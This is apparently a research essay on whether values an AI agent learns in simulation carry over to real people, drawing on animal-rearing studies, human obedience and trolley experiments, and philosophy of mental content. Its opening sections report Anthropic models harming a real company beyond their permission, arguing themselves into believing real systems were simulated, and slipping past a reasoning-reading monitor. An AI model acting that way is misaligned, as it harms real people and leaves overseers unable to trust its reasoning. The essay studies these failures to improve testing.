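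Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded to information about permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited replays. When the researchers added a registration record showing that the business was years old, the rate was 67%. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of those cases involved only viewing pages or data. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. Making the scene look more real would not have corrected this model, because it had already identified the company as real and its mistake was about whether it had permission.

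### Looking inside

Anthropic also looked for signs that the models' internal activity didn't match what they wrote. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely internal activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the activity for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" was elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text, although the model wrote none of them.

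A second tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal activity into a paragraph describing it. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had a description containing some sign that the environment was real. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a simulated payment page, while the description referred to a real one. The tool also described some of the model's later answers as rationalisations. It did so consistently for 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its surroundings simulated, and for 10 of 210 comparable answers from the research model.

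Anthropic calls these readings weak and, on their own, inconclusive. The autoencoder's output can include things that the activity does not contain, and scores for single words are hard to interpret. The descriptions of rationalising could also have an innocent explanation, since a model writing an argument for continuing will have internal activity about arguing for continuing, whether or not it believes the argument.

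The signals of "real" in the model's activity have a similar weakness. A model deciding whether a page is real has to represent both possibilities, so finding a representation of "real" doesn't show that the model believes the page is real. A probe can likewise find a concept that the network doesn't use. In both cases, the developers would need to change the activity and see whether the model's actions changed too. The template lens and the autoencoder do agree with each other and with the model's inconsistent answers, which makes it somewhat more likely that the model had a doubt it didn't state.

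### Why Anthropic withdrew its explanation

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had been led, arguably reasonably, to believe that the real systems were simulated. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also listed two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It still held that the set-up had contributed. In September, the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards deciding that the systems were simulated. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements, which it had relied on in July because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

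On the July reading, the models honestly mistook real systems for simulated ones. They had been told that they were offline, and exercises of this kind often include realistic details. Their training may have encouraged the same mistake, because many training environments really are simulations. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. A model with this history might assume it was in a simulation whenever it was unsure.

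According to the September reading, the drive to finish the task shaped the conclusion, because honest mistakes should go in both directions and nearly all of these errors favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument when they asked models whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 treated an instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All 15 kinds supported the conclusion that he was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model they compared. But because he was real, the researchers might have more easily overlooked poor arguments for the correct answer.

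A training result also favours the September reading. Anthropic has training environments in which the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly from concern that they made the model lazy. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider set of these environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model 4.1. These environments teach a model when to give up, not how to recognise a simulation, so the improvement suggests that the drive to finish tasks had been distorting the model's judgement. Anthropic says it has not found a definite root cause.

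Both readings could also be partly true. People can talk themselves into sincere beliefs, and a model might too. The decline in Mythos 5's answers from 88% to almost zero would fit a belief that began as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias probably served the assigned task rather than some other goal, though they call this difficult to analyse.

METR, an independent evaluator, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. Its findings do not appear to be public yet. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different document and is based solely on that report.

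### Why a simulated replication cannot settle it

Anthropic then built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

In 76% of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the computer systems as real but described the people or organisations it met as bots or actors. It never wrote, in any harmful run, that both were real. The newer models did severe harm only when they had expressed the belief that their surroundings were simulated.

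The models were right that the systems were simulated, so the replication cannot show whether they reached that conclusion through careful reasoning or as an excuse. Clues such as human messages that read as if an AI had written them may have justified the conclusion. To remove this confound, Anthropic would have to give the models real systems that they could harm. The rates are also probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because the AI running each scenario was trying to bring out bad behaviour.

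The incident records partly avoid this problem because their evidence came from real systems. Anthropic placed newer models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan and let each take one turn. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. But when placed at the point where the research model had recognised a real company, Opus 5 never stopped within ten turns, and Mythos 5.1 stopped in only about 14% of runs. The newer models were continuing another model's actions, which may have made it easier to object or harder to change course.

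In a separate test, Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5, 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its results were fabricated, so its rate is weak evidence of how it would treat a real outsider. The newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, and this evaluation awareness could explain part of their lower rates and make them look better than they are.

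### A gate that opens when it suits the agent

None of these models had learned only from a simulation. Their training had covered real companies and real people, and they could classify harming them as wrong, but they misclassified the real systems in front of them as simulated. The village agent would start with less knowledge of real things and a stronger expectation that anything new was simulated, because everything it had encountered before would have been.

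In these incidents, Mythos 5's judgement of whether a system was real seems to have depended partly on what it was inclined to do next. Testers of a gated value usually assume that the agent first judges whether a situation is real or simulated, and then decides whether to help. A village agent with Mythos 5's fault might recognise an injured man as real when it has nothing else to do, but take him for an illusion when it is late with a delivery. The tests described so far would mostly miss this fault. The usual caption test, for example, gives the agent nothing else to do, so it would miss the second case.

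Developers could test for this by varying how much the agent loses by helping. Suppose they show it the same ambiguous picture of an injured man twice. When it has no errand, it judges him to be real 80% of the time. When stopping would lose it the reward for a long journey, it judges him to be real 30% of the time. Since the picture is the same, the 50-point difference has to come from the errand. The developers should also have fresh copies of the agent, with no errand, judge each scene from the journey, as Anthropic did with the evidence from the incidents. They should repeat the question late in a long task as well as at the start.

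Reading the agent's thoughts was not a reliable way to find the fault. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. The human judges whom Cannell wants to inspect agents' thoughts could make the same mistake, so some of them should see only what the agent did.

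## How humans and animals respond to simulated and real others

Researchers have raised chicks whose only companion was an object on a screen, and monkeys that were not allowed to see a face. Like the village agent, these animals grew up without seeing the real thing. Because Byrnes and Cannell both base their agents on brains, the animals are the closest thing we have to an agent raised in a sandbox. Adult humans provide evidence in the opposite direction, because they learned to care about people in the real world and psychologists can observe how they treat simulated or imaginary victims.

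### Chicks raised with a virtual object

A newly hatched chick imprints on the first conspicuous object it sees, which means it becomes attached to the object and tries to stay near it. In a farmyard the object is usually the mother hen, but the chick's innate preferences are loose enough that it will also imprint on a coloured shape on a monitor.

Justin Wood's laboratory uses newborn chicks to study how vision develops. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) explains that chicks can walk on their first day and grow up without a caregiver, so researchers can control everything they see. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) describes one of the chambers, a white plastic box 66 centimetres long with monitors on two opposite sides. The box contains no solid objects, and the chick eats grain because grain doesn't keep a fixed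 shape. The monitors show a single virtual object with a different colour and shape on each of its two faces. The object turns once every six seconds and switches monitors every two hours, while cameras in the ceiling record the chick.

*A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) reports that a chick can recognise the first object of its life from new angles, even after seeing only three images of it, 15 degrees apart. Simple matching of the images on the retina cannot explain this, so the chick seems to have learned something about the object itself.

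The simulation can be too bare, though. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024) compared 11 chicks raised with an object that had surface features and 12 raised with a line drawing. Each chick saw its object from a 60-degree range of angles, and the researchers tested each chick on 12 ranges. They concluded that chicks need experience with surface features to develop object recognition. An agent raised in a simulated village drawn only in outline might likewise fail to recognise its neighbours from new angles, even though Cannell may be right that a simbox's exact physics matter little.

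The tests also took place on monitors, so these experiments don't show whether a chick that had imprinted on a virtual object would follow a solid copy of it. They do show that an innate urge to stay near a parent can attach to something that cannot feed or protect the chick. A developer who saw only the chick's attachment could easily mistake it for success.

### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

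Cannell's main example of proxy matching is a crude face detector that babies have from birth. If monkeys have one too, a monkey that has never seen a face should still be interested in the first face it sees.

Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any face. When the monkeys were first shown photographs, they preferred both human and monkey faces and could tell individuals of each species apart. Sugita then let each monkey see either human or monkey faces for a month. Soon afterwards, the monkeys could distinguish faces of the species they had seen, but they had great difficulty relearning to distinguish faces of the other species.

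This suggests that an innate detector can persist in an animal that grows up without seeing its target, so the village agent's detector might still respond to real people on release. But it also suggests that the first faces an animal sees can narrow its concept within weeks, and the first faces the village agent sees would be those of villagers.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, found by contrast that three rhesus macaques raised without seeing faces did not develop normal face patches, which are regions of the visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. The monkeys were raised by hand by keepers wearing welders' masks. They had toys and moving, fur-covered surrogates, could hear and smell other monkeys, and played with their keepers several times a day. Brain scans showed four or five face patches in four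 normally raised monkeys, but face-selective responses in the three deprived monkeys were weak, inconsistent or absent. The deprived monkeys' regions for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in roughly the usual places, and they had more hand-selective tissue than the normal monkeys (311 cubic millimetres on average, against 202).

The researchers also tracked the monkeys' eyes while they looked at pictures, 19 of which prominently showed both faces and hands. All four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Keepers wearing gloves had fed and played with the deprived monkeys, so hands were probably the most important things those monkeys had seen. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces matter in their daily lives.

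They also dispute Sugita's result. His deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was their ability to tell faces apart. That weakens the case for an innate detector without refuting it, since a small study can easily miss a real preference. The two experiments also made different comparisons, and a monkey could find faces more interesting than objects but less interesting than hands.

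Age may matter too. Arcaro and colleagues showed the deprived monkeys no faces until they were more than 90 days old, by which time an innate interest could have faded. The review *Face processing in animal models* (2024) cites work on three-week-old rhesus macaques, also raised without seeing faces, that supports a coarse early representation of faces. Arcaro and colleagues reply that an innate preference which disappears without experience is weak and hard to distinguish from a learned one. This is a fair theoretical point, but the difference matters to an engineer because a detector that works for the first few weeks could still guide learning if the right examples arrived in time.

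Seeing faces later only partly reversed the effects of face deprivation. *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning* (Sharma and Livingstone, 2025) tested three face-deprived monkeys two, three and five years after they had begun to see faces. The two with less experience still preferred to look at hands, while the one with five years of it had lost this bias. In all three, neurons that would normally respond selectively to faces responded to a mixture of faces and hands. The researchers could work out from normal monkeys' neurons which of 18 monkeys was in a picture and whether its expression was threatening or neutral. They could do neither with the deprived monkeys, including the one whose gaze suggested it had recovered.

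### What the innate part might consist of

If monkeys have no face template, something else has to explain why face patches appear in the same places in nearly every normal brain. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) proposes that the innate part is a map of the visual field. Neurons for the centre of gaze favour small, curved shapes, and those for the edges of the visual field favour large, straight ones. An infant looks straight at faces, which are curved, so faces keep activating the same part of the map until it specialises in them. The paper notes that children who played a lot of Pokémon developed brain regions selective for the game's characters in the same way.

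On this account, the environment mostly determines what an agent's concept covers. A village agent with a similarly general bias towards small, round, moving things would form its concept from the ones in the village. That would probably be enough for it to recognise villagers, but the bias would do little to make it respond to real people if they looked different from villagers.

Adult animals with normal childhoods can also respond to innate signals from the wrong object. Harvard Medical School describes a study by Margaret Livingstone, who also worked on the face experiments, based on eight observations of five macaque mothers. Mothers that had recently given birth could bond with a stuffed toy much as they would with an infant. Livingstone thinks the attachment depends more on soft texture than on sight or sound. The sample is small, but one of the strongest values an animal has seems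 to have been triggered by a surface match. In the wild, softness nearly always indicates an infant, so there was little selection pressure for a better check.

### People who knew the victim was virtual

In Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know this. In one version, 65% of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts, despite the actor's screams.

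*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) repeated the procedure in virtual reality with an obviously computer-generated woman, who all participants knew was not real. The procedure called for 20 shocks. For 23 participants, she was visible and audible, and complained more and more as the shocks increased. For the other 11, she disappeared after a short introduction and answered only in text, without protesting.

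| | Woman visible (23 people) | Woman hidden (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the last shock | 6 | 0 |
| Wanted to stop at some point | 12 | 1 |
| Heart rate at rest, in beats per minute | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Heart rate near the end of the test | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Median wait before penalising her first silence near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

The most telling measure is how long participants waited after the woman stopped answering near the end. Under the rules, silence counted as a wrong answer, but those who could see her usually hesitated, and eight of them read the question out again. Two participants admitted stressing the correct answers to help her. This behavior made no sense for people who were certain that nobody was there, and some said they had to keep reminding themselves of that.

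Sweating also increased more in the group that could see her. In Byrnes's terms, the steering part was responding to the woman even though the world model had correctly classified her as unreal.

The evidence that people acted differently is weaker. If withdrawing had nothing to do with seeing the woman, all six withdrawals would still have fallen in the larger group about 7.5% of the time. But the researchers excluded one person who had stopped after only five shocks, so six may be an undercount. The hidden woman also never protested, so the difference might come from the visible woman's complaints rather than the sight of her.

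Seventeen of the 23 participants gave every shock, and some said they could do so only because they knew it was not real. Their comments suggest a gated value, but we cannot tell how much of the obedience was due to the gate, because there was no matching group who believed the virtual woman was real. The gate may not explain all of it, since most of Milgram's volunteers also obeyed when they thought the victim was real, and the virtual woman protested less violently than his actor.

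### Imaginary harm and apparently real harm

Two other experiments did include a group who thought the harm was real. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 painful shocks. Participants could spend up to £1 per shock to weaken or prevent it, and any money they kept could be multiplied by up to ten. They had met the other volunteer and felt a mild shock themselves, and they watched the volunteer's hand react in a recorded video that they believed was live.

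A separate group of 26 read a short description and said they would keep £1.53 on average, while the people who faced the apparently real choice kept £12.52. Only 7% of those who read the description said they would keep anything, but everyone who faced the apparently real choice kept some money. Of 88 people surveyed beforehand, 74% had predicted the opposite, that people would protect the victim more when the situation was real.

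The money was real as well as the victim, so the difference doesn't by itself show that people care less about real victims than imaginary ones. An imaginary £20 is easy to give up. People given the written version also made one decision about the whole sum, whereas the other group made 20 small ones. In a follow-up experiment, FeldmanHall and colleagues gradually added context to the imaginary version, and the answers moved step by step towards the real behaviour. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from details missing from the description.

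In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets told students that a machine would shock a cage of five mice in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send the shock to a cage with one mouse. No mouse received a shock. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% let the timer run out, while 34% of the 83 students who only read about the choice said they would. Real stakes made people more willing to cause harm both here and in the experiment with money, but the harm served to reduce total harm in this experiment and to bring personal gain in the other. So no general correction would turn answers about imaginary cases into predictions of real behaviour.

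The students had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas. Those who favoured harming one to save many were more likely to say they would press the button for imaginary mice, but the ratings did not reliably predict what people did with real mice, though they did predict how much doubt and discomfort people felt. Part of the mismatch may arise because the ratings measured whether an act was appropriate, not whether the person would do it. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (2013) found that people answer "is it acceptable?" and "would you do it?" differently even when the dilemma is hypothetical. Among 240 participants, closeness to the victim affected what people said they would do more than what they judged acceptable.

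Disbelief was also a problem, because the students at the cages were on average 55% certain that no shock would come. They were still uncomfortable (5.34 on a seven-point scale), and how sceptical they were did not affect the main results. This is consistent with people having some concern for a possible victim, but they might also have given little thought to whether a shock would come until the experimenter asked.

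In a larger experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants could let two people receive a real, painful shock or redirect it to a third person. Answers to imaginary dilemmas predicted these choices moderately well, so the earlier null result probably understated the connection. Dries Bostyn himself, however, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Plunkett and Greene (2019), who criticised the mouse experiment, agree that studying hypothetical judgements cannot replace studying real decisions.

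Participants faced the choice twice, and about a third changed their decision the second time, mostly to divide the pain more fairly. This complicates any plan to show the village agent a long series of accidents, because its response to each victim may depend on what happened to the earlier ones.

### Telling imagination from perception

The brain has to answer a version of the simulated-or-real question constantly, because imagining something activates much of the same machinery as seeing it. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested two explanations. The brain might keep track of what it has chosen to imagine and discount it, or it might treat strong signals as real and weak ones as imagined. They gave each participant only one critical trial, because people quickly learn that real images are sometimes present. The results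 favoured signal strength, and they suggested that imagined and perceived signals mix. A simplified version of the idea is

$$S = P + I, \qquad \text{judge the event real if } S > \theta$$

where $P$ is the signal from the eyes, $I$ is the signal from imagination and $\theta$ is a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. A faint pattern with a strength of 0.3 would not seem real, and neither would an imagined one at 0.4. Together they reach 0.7, and the person reports seeing the pattern clearly. This agrees with an earlier finding by Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, that people who imagine a striped pattern become readier to report that same pattern on a screen.

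A sense that something is real can also differ from a belief that it is. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) gives the example of a lucid dream, which feels real to a dreamer who knows it is not. Slater's participants similarly felt that what they experienced was real while knowing it was not.

If the village agent works this way, a caption that says "this is real" might change its belief without changing its sense of reality. A silent photograph is a weak signal compared with a villager who moves and shouts, so the agent might treat the photograph as something like a daydream whatever the caption says. The developers could vary vividness and the caption separately by showing a vivid and a faint version of the same accident under each caption. If vividness changed the agent's willingness to help and the caption did not, the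 caption test would not show that the agent had no gate.

An agent's values should still respond to some unreal events. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) point out that imagination supports planning and decision-making, but at the risk of mistaking a simulation for reality. An agent that plans by imagining outcomes has to react to an imagined injury, or it would have no reason to reject a plan that causes one. A scene can therefore get a high assessor score whether the agent thinks it is real, simulated or merely possible.

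### Differences between brains and artificial agents

The human results are a poor guide to whether the village agent's concern will transfer, because the agent would have to transfer it in the opposite direction, from simulated people to real ones. Slater's participants could respond to a crude figure because they already knew what a suffering person looks and sounds like, and the figure had enough of those features to remind them. An agent that had met only crude figures would have to recognise suffering in real people, who are far more detailed than anything it had learned from.

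People in laboratories also have motives that an agent may lack. They have promised to take part, they want the experimenter's approval and they are curious about the machine. Developers could leave such motives out of an agent, or add them by accident, so the size of the gap between judgement and action in people is a poor guide to its size in an agent. That people have a gap at all is more relevant, because the Claude models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested also did better in their written answers than in their actions with a simulated robot.

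The monkeys' slow and partial recovery may not apply to artificial networks either. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image that contained a face from the training set of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The network still developed units that preferred faces, and it could categorise and distinguish faces without a significant loss, though the units were less specialised than usual. However, it had learned from real photographs of other things, while the village agent would have seen no real photographs. Engineers can also control how fast a network keeps learning, while a monkey's brain becomes less flexible with age.

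The biologists had only three deprived monkeys, while developers could run rearing experiments on hundreds of copies of the agent. For example, they could raise some copies in a village without children, introduce a child when the copies are different ages, and measure whether and how soon they start to protect it. The child would still be simulated, but if only the copies that met children early ever learned to protect them, the developers would know that the order of the agent's experiences matters and that the agent may be hard to correct after release.

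## Why passing every test may not settle what the concept refers to

Suppose the village agent passes every test. It helps the actors in staged accidents and ignores the harmless versions. A probe trained on villagers finds injuries in photographs of real people, the thought assessors score both domains alike, and captions about what is real make no difference. Its developers then know a lot about what activates its value representation, but they may still not know its reference, which is what it is about.

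Burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm as reliably as a burning sofa does, but people call the toast a false alarm because the device's makers and owners agree that it is for detecting fires. Nobody has decided what would count as a false alarm for the village agent, and after release the agent might decide for itself.

### Four contents that fit the same results

The argument that tests cannot settle the question has four steps:

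1. Developers can run only a finite number of tests before release, and each one records what the agent does or what happens in its network.
2. At least four contents fit all the results. The representation could be about harm to persons, harm to persons or simulated persons, whatever looks like harm to a person, or whatever sets off the innate signal that trained the agent's assessors.
3. If two contents predict the same results, the results give no reason to prefer either.
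4. The results therefore do not select one content.

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Developers can rule out some contents, as the paint test rules out "red things". The four in the list are harder to separate, partly because the tests use stand-ins. An actor's injury is fake, so the agent passes the test by responding to something that only looks like harm. The agent was fooled if its representation is about harm to persons, but it made no mistake if the representation is about whatever looks like harm. The developers record "helped" in both cases, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

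The third step follows from Bayes' rule, because test results change the odds between two possible contents only if the results are more likely under one than the other. Passing is equally likely under "harm to persons" and "whatever looks like harm", so developers who began by thinking the first twice as likely as the second will still think so after 300 successful tests.

Preferring the simplest interpretation may not settle what the concept refers to. One could object that physics has the same problem, since no finite set of measurements singles out one law, and that physicists mostly handle it by preferring simple laws. Developers could likewise prefer "harm to persons" as the simplest content. But it is not obviously the simplest for an agent that has met only villagers, and networks sometimes learn a goal nobody intended, as the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun shows.

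### Frogs, flies and pellets

Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Suppose that a representation is about whatever causes it. Dogs cause a person's "dog" representation, but so does a fox in poor light. The person seems to have mistaken a fox for a dog. But on this simple causal theory, the representation is about dogs or foxes, so the person was right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because one can always add the awkward case to the content with an "or".

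On the theory that a representation refers to whatever makes it fire, the village agent's representation would refer to real people if they made it fire. It would also refer to shop dummies if they made it fire. A transfer test would immediately settle what the representation refers to, but the answer would be useless because the agent could never be wrong.

The standard example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. It usually catches a fly, but it will also snap at a pellet. If its detector represents flies, the frog is wrong about the pellet, but if the detector represents small, dark, moving things, the frog is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains Fodor's objection to the obvious answer that evolution built the detector to catch flies. Fodor assumes for the sake of argument that every fly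 near the frog is small, dark and moving, and that everything small, dark and moving near it is a fly. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so usefulness cannot show which of them the detector is for.

*Darwin and Disjunction* defends the evolutionary answer. It argues that a detector solves a survival problem only under some descriptions, and that theories of animal foraging depend on choosing the right one. A frog needs to eat, and "it catches food" explains its survival in a way that "it catches dark dots" does not. The argument is fairly persuasive for frogs, but in the village, "it protected people" and "it protected simulated people" describe the same successes, and it is less clear which explains why the agent turned out as it did.

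### Causes and history

Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. He summarized this as "Meaning just ain't in the head", a line quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes his example of Twin Earth, a planet that looks just like ours but has a different compound, XYZ, in its lakes and taps. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth know no chemistry and are the same inside. Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, and his double's refers to XYZ.

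We can build the same pair out of agents. Suppose a second agent grew up among real people and, by chance, ended up with exactly the same weights as the village agent. Every behavioural test, probe and similarity score would give the same result for both. If Putnam is right, the second agent's concept is still about people and the village agent's is about villagers. This conclusion is stronger than the one from finite tests, because even infinitely many tests on the two networks would not reveal the difference, and the developers would have to look at the agents' histories.

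Putnam applied the idea to a brain that has always been in a vat and gets its experiences from a computer. *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, by David Chalmers, describes Putnam's conclusion that such a brain's thoughts would be about processes in the computer, so many of them could be true. The village agent is in much the same position, since its network sits outside the simulated world and gets all its inputs from that world. If Putnam's conclusion applies to the agent, its concept of a person would refer to villagers, and the agent would be making an error when a real person activated the representation.

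The developers want that error, but relying on an error is uncomfortable. A cuckoo chick depends on its foster parents' mistake, and some species have evolved to recognise cuckoo eggs and throw them out. An agent that learned what villagers were could similarly conclude that it had been mistaking strangers for people, and stop doing so.

Fred Dretske proposed a way to separate errors from correct uses of a representation. During a training period, a teacher makes sure that the learner's representation responds only to dogs. The representation's content is fixed once training ends, so any later response to a fox is a mistake. On this account, the village agent's training would end on release, and its concept would be about the villagers it had trained on.

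Fodor raised two objections, and both apply to the agent. First, learning has no clear end, least of all in an agent designed to go on learning after release. Second, if a fox had appeared on the last day of training, it would have set off the representation too, so the learner could equally have learned "dog or fox". A real person shown to the village agent a day before release would presumably have set off its representation, so perhaps it learned "villager or real person". A theory of what thoughts are about can't resolve this by saying that the teacher meant dogs or the developers meant people, because it would then rely on what their thoughts were about, which is the kind of fact it is supposed to explain.

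Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. Foxes set off the "dog" representation only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would still set it off. The representation is about dogs because its other links depend on its link to dogs.

Developers could test a rough version of this by training one copy of the agent to stop responding to villagers and checking whether it also stops responding to real people, then doing the reverse with another copy. If the response to people depends on the response to villagers and not the other way round, the theory implies that the concept is about villagers. Retraining would be a crude test because Fodor meant that breaking one link would break the other at the same instant, without further learning.

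A better simulation would make the result less informative about what the concept refers to. The encyclopedia's entry on causal theories describes jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade. The links from the two minerals to the representation depend on each other equally, because whatever broke one would break both. On Fodor's theory, the representation is therefore not about jadeite, nephrite, or even jade. Similarly, an agent that could not tell simulated villagers from people would be ideal for a transfer test, but on this theory its concept would have no content.

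### What the representation is for

Temperature and air pressure both affect the height of a column of mercury, so the same glass tube could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. Whether it measures temperature or pressure depends on its function. Philosophers who apply this idea to minds usually think a representation gets its function from its history, specifically from what natural selection or learning kept it for.

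They disagree about how to describe that function. Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the animal that uses the representation. The frog's tongue mechanism survived because it delivered food, which it did when the representation coincided with food, so she takes the content to be "frog food here". Karen Neander looks at what the detector can respond to. A frog's eye cannot detect nutrition, so evolution cannot have selected it for doing so, and she takes the content to be closer to "something small, dark and moving".

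On Millikan's theory, the village agent's concept is about whatever had to be present for its help to succeed during training. That was an injured villager or perhaps, more broadly, someone who needed help. On Neander's theory, the content is a set of visible features, because the agent's cameras cannot detect whether a body consists of cells or bits. The concept would then apply correctly to both a real injured person and a good dummy. However, Neander offered her theory for perception, and the agent's concept of harm may draw on much more than what it sees.

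Dretske's example of ocean bacteria fits the fourth candidate, the innate signal. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their part of the sea leads down to mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them upward to their deaths. We might say that the magnets are for finding safe mud and have failed, or that they are for finding magnetic north and have worked. In the village agent, the innate signal could correspond to magnetic north, since it accompanied harm throughout training and the assessors learned from it directly.

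Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. If the agent learns that a cry, then smoke, then a reading on a hospital monitor can each mean that someone is hurt, no fixed list of signs captures what its representation is for. This would count against the view that the concept refers to "whatever looks like harm". It is weaker evidence against the view that the concept refers to the innate signal, because the agent may have learned every new sign through that signal.

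Selection can also reward something other than what a creature wants. In a story by Paul Pietroski, colour-blind animals called kimu acquire a mutation that lets them detect red, and they enjoy the sight so much that they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the hill is safe. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state means "no snorf here", although no kimu has ever thought about snorf. Pietroski finds it more plausible that the state means "red".

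Suppose that Cannell's human judges keep the agents that run to injured villagers, and that some of these agents run because they cannot bear screaming. The judges selected them for protecting people, so under Millikan's theory, their representation might well be about protecting people. Yet they will not help a man who has fainted, because he is silent. A favourable answer from this theory would therefore not reassure a developer much, since the developer needs to know what the agent wants as well as what its training rewarded.

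### The most sensible interpretation

Donald Davidson held that a creature's thoughts have the contents that a well-informed interpreter would assign if the interpreter assumed the creature was mostly right about its surroundings. David Lewis added that the interpreter should prefer more natural properties, meaning those that mark real similarities. "Green" is a better interpretation of someone's word than "green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards", even if everything the person has said so far fits both.

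This provides the tie-break that the third step of the argument lacks. It rules out gerrymandered contents such as "persons seen before release", but is less decisive about whether the concept covers the villagers. An interpreter who wants the agent to have been right about its village will say that it does. One who looks for the most natural property might choose "being that can suffer". If the villagers are simple scripts, that choice excludes them and means the agent was wrong about all of them.

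The best interpretation given the evidence may still predict the network's behaviour poorly. Lewis's rule concerns what we should take the agent to mean. When the network encounters something new, it may not behave as the most natural interpretation implies, although training might happen to favour simple patterns.

### Villagers as real digital objects

Chalmers rejects the idea, suggested by the theories so far, that an agent raised in a simulation learned about things that do not exist. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* he argues that a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation has mostly true beliefs, because its world is real and made of bits. Chalmers (2018) argues more generally in *The Virtual and the Real* that virtual objects are real digital objects, not fictions. On this view, the village agent really did rescue somebody from under a cart, although the person and the cart were both digital.

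Chalmers draws a distinction between words that matters for the agent. For someone in a simulation, "hair" and "Tucson" refer to virtual hair and virtual Tucson, which are different things from ours. The reference of "friend" and "action" does not shift so easily. A being in a simulation can have friends in our sense of the word if those friends have minds, either because they too are plugged in or because computation is enough for consciousness. Chalmers calls such terms semantically neutral, meaning that Twin Earth thought experiments do not apply to them.

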